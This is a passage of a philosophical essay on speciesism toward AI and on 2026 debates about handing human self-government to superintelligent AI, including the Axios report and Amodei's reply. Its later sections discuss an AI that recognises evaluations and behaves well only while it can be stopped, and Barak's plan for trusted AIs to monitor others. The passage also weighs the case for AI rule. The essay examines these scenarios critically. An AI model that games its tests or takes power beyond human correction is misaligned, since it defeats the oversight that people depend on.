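Singer's argument applies easily to a conscious machine that already exists. If it can suffer, being made of silicon no more justifies hurting it than having four legs justifies hurting an animal. The argument matters even if we aren't certain that machines can suffer. If each of a thousand programs had a 1% chance of being able to feel pain, we should expect about ten of them to be able to feel it.

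The argument is much harder to apply to machines that nobody has built. The pig in the crate has interests now, and the farmer ignores them. If we never build a digital mind, there is nobody whose interests we have ignored. Someone like Shiller could still say that we should have created happier beings than ourselves, but that accuses us of doing less good than we could, not of discrimination.

| What someone does | Is it speciesist by Singer's test? |
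|---|---|
| Torments a conscious AI for fun because it isn't human | Yes |
| Rescues a person instead of a conscious program that has much less to lose | No, because their interests aren't equal |
| Decides not to build conscious machines | No, because there is nobody whose interests they ignore |
| Fights machines that are trying to kill everyone | No, since they would fight humans who tried it |
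| Doesn't mind if every human dies, provided that AI survives | It gives human interests no weight, which is the same fault in reverse |

If Musk's testimony is accurate, the last row describes Page.

Singer himself discussed replacement in *Practical Ethics*. He asked whether it would be wrong to kill an animal painlessly if you then created another that was just as happy. He thought this might be acceptable for creatures that live only in the moment, but not for beings who know they have a future and want to live it. By that standard, people are not replaceable. (He has since moved towards a form of utilitarianism that makes this view harder to defend.)

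### "Which side are you on?"

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He thought that the universe has no point of view, so we are neither important nor unimportant to it, but that we are important to ourselves. In his view, even our concern for animals is a human concern, and we can't step outside our humanity to check whether it is justified.

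Williams imagined wise, fair-minded and benevolent aliens who come to Earth, study us carefully and conclude that this part of the universe would be better if they removed us. In his story, some people find their reasoning convincing and want to help. Williams thought the right question for these people was "Which side are you on?" Musk asked Page almost the same question.

Williams is right that the victims don't have to judge the plan as if they were neutral observers. But loyalty alone can't show that your side deserves to win. A decent German in 1944 might have answered Williams's question by helping the Allies, because the German government was murdering people. His question may seem so powerful because, in his story, the aliens are the ones who plan to do away with people. If humans were instead about to exterminate peaceful aliens, few of us would think that people who tried to protect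 the aliens had betrayed anyone.

### Keeping things that already exist

G. A. Cohen was a Marxist philosopher, but in "Rescuing Conservatism" he defended one conservative attitude. He thought that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something a bit better. He loved his Oxford college, All Souls, and didn't want it turned into a different institution that might be more useful. He also had an old pencil eraser that he wouldn't have swapped for a new one.

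Cohen argues that we value particular things, not just the amount of value they contain. If you swapped a good painting for a slightly better one, the total beauty might go up, but you would still have lost the first painting. Shiller argues as if the Earth's resources should go to whoever could produce the most wellbeing with them. If Cohen is right, Shiller overlooks the loss of the people, languages and friendships that already exist.

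This reason can't outweigh every possible gain, and Cohen didn't say it could. Suppose humanity is worth 1 and its successors would be worth 1,000. Even if we counted existing things a hundred times over, we would still have to make the swap. His argument is therefore stronger against replacing us with something slightly better than with something vastly better.

But Cohen's argument gives us no reason to object to adding new things. He would have had less reason to object if someone had built a better college nearby. If digital minds could have nearly all the resources in the universe while humans kept a small share, as Shulman and Bostrom propose, we would not need to destroy one valuable thing to get another.

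Cohen's argument would also apply to machines once they existed. A conscious AI with friends and projects would be valuable too, so we would have a reason not to delete it just because a better model had come out.

### Loyalty to your family

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery favours humans because they are her own kind, much as she favours her relatives over random people with similar traits. She certainly wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She accepts that a general theory of value on which only biological humans counted would be hard to justify, but she doesn't think she needs one. She expects most people to share her preference and hopes they will act on it together.

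Panickssery doesn't object to humanity changing very slowly, as long as each generation comes from the last and approves of the next. She compares two ways that chimpanzees might be replaced. In one, they gradually evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She thinks building AI successors would be more like the second.

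She describes her preference as hardwired, but to be justified it also needs our approval. One reader replied that he too had a hardwired urge, to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Most of us are glad to love our families when we think about it, but we are often ashamed of wanting revenge.

We can also love beings who aren't related to us, as adoptive parents do. Someone who had raised a machine might come to love it as their child, and family loyalty would then be a reason to protect it.

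And a species isn't much like a family. If most people felt much loyalty to strangers on another continent, they would give them more money. But Panickssery's argument may not need loyalty to the species, because nearly everyone loves some particular humans and wouldn't want them to die or lose their hope of grandchildren.

### You don't have to be the best

Perhaps people may protect themselves and those they love without having to show that they deserve to exist more than anyone else. For example, you may refuse to give up your house even if a brilliant pianist would enjoy it more than you do.

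Alexander tests this idea in *Should The Future Be Human?* (January 2024). He imagines that astronomers detect a huge alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are far more advanced than we are, are probably conscious, and have hopes and dreams like ours. He asks whether we should defeat them with a computer virus if we could, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. Alexander thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than who is superior, and that aliens who want to kill us aren't as superior as they believe.

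The case for resisting the fleet is overwhelming, but it rests on the wrongness of murder. It therefore doesn't settle whether we may refuse Shiller's peaceful extinction, in which nobody violates anyone's rights.

For that we need a permission to put ourselves first. Samuel Scheffler proposed one in the 1980s. He thought that each of us may give our own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple M. You may then refuse to make a sacrifice if

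M × your loss > the gain to others

If replacing us would take 1 unit of wellbeing from humans and give their successors 1,000, we could refuse only if M was more than 1,000. We would then be counting human wellbeing as over 1,000 times more important than theirs, which is a lot of favouritism even from a parent towards a child.

However, most people don't think the right to refuse depends on a sum like this. You don't have to give up your life so that a surgeon can use your organs to save five patients, or even ten. Those patients exist and will die if you refuse, whereas successors who are never created lose nothing. If you may refuse the surgeon, it is hard to see why we may not refuse to be replaced.

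The philosopher Shelly Kagan found a different problem with Scheffler's proposal. If people may give their own interests extra weight, they might also be allowed to poison a relative for an inheritance. The proposal therefore needs a separate rule against harming others.

### What about race and nation?

People have defended segregation, conquest and the exclusion of refugees by saying "we are only protecting our own". If that is a bad excuse when white people use it against black people, why would it be a good one when humans use it against machines?

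Williams thought the comparison with racism failed because racists rarely treat someone's race as a sufficient reason for anything. They usually add false claims about intelligence or character. But "she is a human being" seems to be a good reason to help someone on its own.

This is true of many racists but not all of them. In 1901, the politician Alfred Deakin defended the White Australia policy by telling parliament that the good qualities of Asian immigrants, such as energy and endurance, made them dangerous competitors. His argument didn't depend on believing they were inferior. People who fear that machines will outcompete us sometimes make an uncomfortably similar argument.

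A better answer is that preferring your own doesn't require you to deny other people's moral status. You can pay for your daughter's piano lessons and not for the girl next door's, but you can't steal from that girl to do it, because she counts too. The White Australia policy went well beyond this kind of preference. It shut out people who badly needed somewhere to live and work, and the government deported thousands of Pacific Islanders who were already working in the country.

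Nobody can shut out or deport a machine that doesn't exist. A couple who decide not to have a child aren't discriminating against the child. So people who want to hold off on building conscious machines can answer the comparison with racism fairly easily. (Whether the public gets a say in that decision is a separate dispute.)

Their answer would no longer hold once somebody had built such machines. The machines would be property, as AI systems are now, and "humans first" might then become a defence of something like slavery. If the machines were like us in every way that mattered, we couldn't justify such treatment by saying they weren't human.

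It also matters who has the power. Alexander says it would be very strange to use the word "racist" for Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out. He is right, but humans could end up in either position. We would resemble the colonists if we owned millions of conscious programs, and the Native Americans if a superintelligence wanted our land.

We can therefore test any preference we want to defend by asking whether we would accept it from machines. If loyalty to your own kind excused everything, machines that preferred machines could give the same excuse for getting rid of us. We would be much safer under a rule that lets everyone use what belongs to them to favour their own kind, but forbids anyone to kill, enslave or rob outsiders. An indifferent machine would ignore the rule, but we could follow it ourselves, and it allows most of what Williams, Cohen and Panickssery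 want to protect.

### What a successor would need

It could still be acceptable to leave the future to machines one day, if they were the right kind. Alexander says he can imagine stories that would put him on either side of the argument between Page and Musk. In the hopeful one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember us fondly and make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills us and erases every record of human history to use the atoms.

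Page expected people to merge with machines, in which case we might not have to choose between the two. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant some tools if anyone wanted them to. He also points to chess, where a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but now the human adds nothing. By the time we know how to combine a brain with an AI, the combination will probably be worse than the AI by itself.

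So the machines would have to have the traits Alexander wants in a successor without getting them from us. He gives reasons to doubt that a more intelligent machine would automatically have any of them:

- **Consciousness.** It might come with any sufficiently advanced information processing, in which case anything able to outcompete us would be conscious. But it might also depend on something unusual about brains. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and present AI systems have nothing like them.
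- **Individuality.** Some models already run as millions of copies, but a hive mind made of them could contain a lot of happiness and no friendship.
- **Art.** If people make art mostly to impress each other, machines that aren't separate individuals may have no reason to make any. Music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work.
- **Curiosity.** A machine might study only what helped it to reach its goals, and ruthless training for one goal could remove an interest in philosophy as a waste of time.

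Consciousness seems the most important of these. A future without music would be sad, but without consciousness there would be nobody to miss it. The others are harder to rank, and some may just be things humans happen to like. A mind with no interest in art might have pleasures we can't imagine. If we insisted that our successors share our tastes, Page's accusation would start to look fair.

Musk has a different reason for wanting AI to be curious. In the October interview, he said that an AI built to seek the truth and be curious about the universe would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen, and so would want to keep it. But scientists are often curious about mice, and they sometimes harm or kill the mice they study.

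Alexander's aliens probably have most of the traits on his list, and he would still fight them. He says he would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace us by force. He expects that making a successor we could be proud of will take the same kind of work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate. The two goals must overlap a lot, since we could hardly be proud of a murderer. But we might be able to trust a machine completely as a guardian and still have a good reason not to leave it the universe, because it felt nothing.

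## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

Alexander discusses the idea of a machine as guardian in "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 essay about futures in which people live well but AI directs their society. He argues that government is a service and that services can be automated. He would let a godlike AI choose what to do with the world if we knew it was aligned.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, distinguishes five versions of handover and places them on a scale that starts with human rule.

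| Version | What the name suggests |
|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | People govern, but an AI steps in to protect the constitution, as Turkey's army claimed to do for Atatürk's republic |
| President Claude | An AI holds the highest office |
| Parliament of Angels | Many benevolent AIs decide together |
| Night Watchman | An AI prevents violence and leaves people to run everything else |
| God | An AI arranges the world as it sees fit |

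The Night Watchman comes fourth, though its role sounds modest. It would have to be stronger than every army and government to stop anyone from starting a war or building a dangerous rival, so nobody could remove it from power either.

The comparison with services works best for an AI that people can dismiss. If you hire a bad plumber, you can hire a different one next time. Governments also decide which services to provide and who pays for them, and voters who dislike those decisions can elect a different government. Voters might be able to replace Claude if it were president, but they could not replace an AI with godlike power.

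### The plan in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and four colleagues released in July 2026, is a detailed scenario that ends in something like a handover. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side could destroy the other's computing power, which is meant to deter cheating. People then have about a decade to work on alignment with AI systems of roughly human ability.

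In the epilogue, everyone receives a share of the reachable universe, under rules that forbid slavery and torture. With 10 billion people and 100 billion galaxies, each person gets ten galaxies. One of the authors said they described this arrangement to make the scenario concrete. In practice, the author thought, people should by then mostly be handing such problems to the AIs, if the AIs are good enough at philosophy. The author added that making them that good might be very hard, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

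The delay would give people much more time to find out whether they could trust the machines. But in this scenario, only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s. By the time people had to decide on a handover, most would have lost the influence that comes from being needed and would have to rely on their votes.

### Teslo on consent

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), her reply to such plans. She recalls someone who builds AI at a large company casually telling her that an AI would end up ruling us all. He didn't want this, but he couldn't see where else superintelligence would lead, and he thought it was much better than everyone dying.

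Teslo objects that even the hopeful versions leave people with no say in the direction of their civilisation. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another.

Agreement on handover would be hard to get. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the general public strongly opposes it. The estimate is one person's impression of a small community, but if it is even roughly right, people who work on AI safety are far more open to handover than the public it would affect.

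#### Does it matter who decides?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wrote the fullest philosophical defence of handover, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, while a visiting scholar at Forethought. The blogger argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, make better decisions, and make them fast enough to handle crises that leave no time for debate. The blogger also points out that we already let representatives decide most things for us and don't let children vote. On this view, democracy is valuable mainly because it tends to produce good decisions, so we should prefer a system that produces better ones.

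John Stuart Mill considered nearly the same proposal in 1861. He imagined a despot of superhuman ability managing all the affairs of a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings could develop under such rule. He thought people grow by taking part in decisions and living with the results. A good AI might understand this and leave many decisions to us, and Bentham's Bulldog expects that it would respect self-government if self-government really mattered. But we would then govern ourselves only as long as the AI allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit compares people in this position to a slave whose kind master never interferes but still has the power to.

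For most individuals, the immediate loss would be small. One vote almost never decides a national election, and people who live under a dictator have no vote to lose. But millions of people would lose the ability to remove a government together. If that ability matters only because it protects us from bad rulers, a perfectly reliable ruler would make it unnecessary. On Mill's or Pettit's view, however, the AI's reliability doesn't fully make up for losing it.

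#### Handover by vote

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would, because nearly all future minds may be digital. One of the essay's proposals is therefore to give digital minds political rights and let them outvote humans.

Suppose a country of a hundred million people gave the vote to 100,000 digital minds, and their number doubled every year. They would be in the majority after ten years. No one would have voted to hand over control, and each step would have looked like an extension of democracy. If the digital minds were conscious, refusing them any vote would be a serious injustice. But the people who create them decide how many there are and what they want, so a company could create a majority that votes the way the company wants.

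To reassure humans, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This resembles Shulman and Bostrom's division of resources, and it would answer much of Teslo's complaint if people governed their part. The arrangement would still depend on the AIs honoring it.

### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but thinks its opponents have nothing better to offer. He says that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is worse or would collapse. He thinks most AI companies, knowing that people don't want a handover, talk about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will think of a plan later.

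One proposal Mowshowitz examines is from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control by using trusted AIs to monitor the others. The trusted systems would have to stay ahead of the misaligned ones, which would have to remain too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz considers Barak's post excellent of its kind. But the plan would require a limit on the speed of progress, and he says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

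Competition could also reduce human control, since companies that insist on it may lose business to those that don't. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever they set out to do.

This is a strong argument against people who want both superintelligence and permanent human control but can't say how to get both, but it doesn't make handing over control acceptable. If the only choices are to hand over control or not to build superintelligence, someone who objects to handing over control has a reason not to build it.

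But not building superintelligence may be unstable too. Suppose training one would cost $100 billion today and the price halved every year. After ten years, it would be under $100 million, and thousands of companies could afford it. A ban would therefore have to restrict chips or research as well as the largest projects, and governments would have to keep enforcing it. Mowshowitz can accept that a ban would be difficult, because he claims only that the other plans are at least as bad as handover.

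### The exchange of 25 November

The dispute reached the AI companies' chief executives in November 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that executives at other companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

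Mills also cited a slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

The rival executives hadn't named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) adds that Altman called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, although not everyone there welcomed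 it.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy in his post, and said that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

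In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei's main complaint is that people confuse letting AI govern with letting it automate particular tasks. He opposes the first and has mixed views on the second. He thinks letting AI drive cars or design cancer drugs would often be desirable and save many lives. He also accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

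#### Who doubts him?

In Williams's view, it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and other Anthropic leaders have supported it much more explicitly. Lovely (2026) objects on different grounds in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, but Lovely argues that building machines to replace people is incompatible with democracy, because nobody voted for it and nobody would. This criticism would apply equally to OpenAI, Meta and any other company with the same aim.

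Mowshowitz, however, found the denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei had said in public. The closest thing to an exception he found was a 2023 slide, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. He also thought that much of the talk about "top AI executives" reflected a line that OpenAI often promotes.

The earlier remarks that Mills collected can support either reading. In February 2026, Amodei told an interviewer that we would want AI to take over decisions when lives are at stake. He has also said that in many cases we will want to stay in charge even if we decide less well. In 2024, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using human values. Deciding what everyone gets to live on is a large part of governing, unlike a task such as braking a car.

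Axios's report and Amodei's denial could both be true, since the report is mainly about the private views of some employees and the denial is about the public views of their chief executive. The companies also compete for the same customers, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before, so none of them was disinterested. Altman, Wang and Amodei all say publicly that they oppose a handover.

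### When tasks add up to government

Under Amodei's distinction, an AI that can overrule parliament is clearly ruling people, unlike one that designs a drug. But much of what governments do consists of tasks, such as setting hospital budgets, deciding who qualifies for benefits and choosing which companies to inspect. An AI could take over each of these because it did that task better, without anyone deciding that it should govern.

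Having a person approve an AI's decisions may not help much. An official who has to approve 1,000 of them in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, and would probably refuse only the ones that looked absurd. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then still have all their current legal powers but no longer know how to use them.

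So it might be more useful to ask whether people could take back each task they give to AI. A city that let AI drive its buses could hire drivers again within a few months. It would be much harder to take back a tax system that no person understood.

Amodei would draw one line at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that "we may want limits" on this and that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He didn't say where the limit should be. The newspaper also reports, citing Anthropic's filing for its share sale, that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Wang, who has a similar worry, finds it hard to imagine humans controlling unrestrained self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic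 CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange.

A company can have machines write most of its code without contradicting these statements, as long as people still understand and direct the work. Outsiders have little way to check whether people do. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that Mowshowitz cites, wants governments to require companies to report how much of this work they have automated.

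### Could we know that an AI was benevolent?

Alexander's argument for the last version on his list holds only if we have established that the AI is fully aligned. In the passage Teslo quotes, Alexander imagines that we "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is. Teslo asks how we could ever do that. We could also be satisfied and wrong, and with the God version we wouldn't be able to correct the mistake.

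Bentham's Bulldog proposes several tests for an AI before a handover. There should be strong evidence that it isn't scheming, either from its behaviour when it had real chances to misbehave or from examining its internal workings. Philosophers should judge it better at philosophy than the best humans. It should have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and it should have done well at something less important, such as running a company. There should then be a period in which people still make the major decisions, mostly in consultation with AI.

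These requirements are sensible, but an AI that wanted power would have strong reason to meet them. Suppose an AI has an even chance of being good, we give it 50 separate tests, and a good AI would pass every one.

| How a bad AI behaves | Chance the AI is good if it passes all 50 tests |
|---|---|
| Each test has a 10% chance of catching it | 99.5% |
| The same, but one bad AI in five recognises every test and behaves well | 83% |
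| Every bad AI recognises every test and behaves well | 50% |

In the last row, we learn nothing from the tests, however many we run. This case is a real possibility, because existing language models often detect that they are being evaluated. Looking inside the AI might reveal a plan that its behaviour conceals, but we would have to trust methods that we had checked only on far less capable minds.

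The most important difference between running a company and ruling the world is that a company's owners, the courts and the police can stop its AI. The AI can take that into account, so its record at the company may not show how it would behave when nobody could stop it, and the first real test of that would be the handover itself.

#### An AI that keeps changing

One of the tests creates a further problem. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to be willing to revise its values, because a machine that preserved today's values forever could also preserve our moral mistakes. Any past society that had made its values permanent would have left us something terrible. But if the AI's values can change, testing them today can't guarantee what they will be in a century. If an AI had a 0.1% chance each year of changing permanently for the worse, there would be a 63% chance of this happening within a thousand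 years.

Human governments change for the worse far more often than that, but people can usually replace them eventually. An AI that nobody can replace needs to be much more reliable than a government. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests having several AIs from different companies agree before acting. This would help if their faults were independent, but less so if learning from the same text had given them the same faults.

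#### How sure would we have to be?

Suppose a good AI would produce a future worth 1, a bad one a future worth 0, and continued human control a future worth h. On average, handing over control is better only if the chance that the AI is good is greater than h.

Someone who thinks that humans with good AI advisers would achieve 80% of what is possible should therefore want to be more than 80% sure that an AI would be good before handing it control. Bentham's Bulldog is much more pessimistic about people, and guesses that if there are moral truths, a future without handover would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible one. Taken literally, this would justify handing control to an AI that was 98% likely to be bad, if there were no better option.

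Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence of alignment before AI is given control, and so doesn't recommend that gamble. This makes sense if we can wait, since a century of further testing would put only a tiny part of the universe out of reach. But much of the disagreement is about how humans would behave. Those who expect humans to spread cruelty across the galaxy will accept a riskier AI than those who expect us to do passably well.

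### Could we agree on behalf of our grandchildren?

Even if we somehow knew the AI was good and everyone alive voted to hand over control, people born later would live under a ruler they hadn't chosen and couldn't remove.

Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to do this. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he wrote that the earth belongs to the living. He worked out from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that. Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who enjoy these may fairly inherit some of the obligations incurred in making them.

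Madison's reply is the best case for a binding handover. If an AI ended disease and war, later generations would benefit enormously, and most might be grateful. But their gratitude wouldn't mean they had consented, especially if the AI had shaped their education and could influence what they wanted. And the people who inherited the debts Madison had in mind could still change their government.

Every generation makes some choices that its descendants can't undo, such as driving species to extinction. Some constitutions also contain clauses that can't be amended. Germany's protects human dignity and democracy this way, after the Nazis had used legal means to destroy both. These clauses limit later voters in order to preserve their ability to govern themselves, which an irrevocable handover to AI would take away.

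Bentham's Bulldog compares handing control to AI with leaving the world to the next generation, whose values we can't control either. The comparison works for the people who hand over control, since they lose power in both cases, but not for their grandchildren, who would inherit that power only if it weren't given to AI.

"AI 2040" raises the same question on a smaller scale. One reader worried that religious believers would ask their AIs to keep them faithful forever, and that others would do the same to prove their own devotion. An adult might be free to make such a promise, but if the AI also kept the believer's children faithful, in a distant galaxy with nobody else to talk to, the children would never have had a choice.

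Refusing to hand control to AI also affects later generations, because some people may die of diseases that a superintelligence would have cured. But a generation that refuses leaves the next one free to decide differently, as long as it keeps the AI it already has under control. A reversible handover, with a real vote every 19 years and an AI that would reliably step down, would largely meet Jefferson's objection. The AI would have to give up power even when it was sure the voters were making a mistake.
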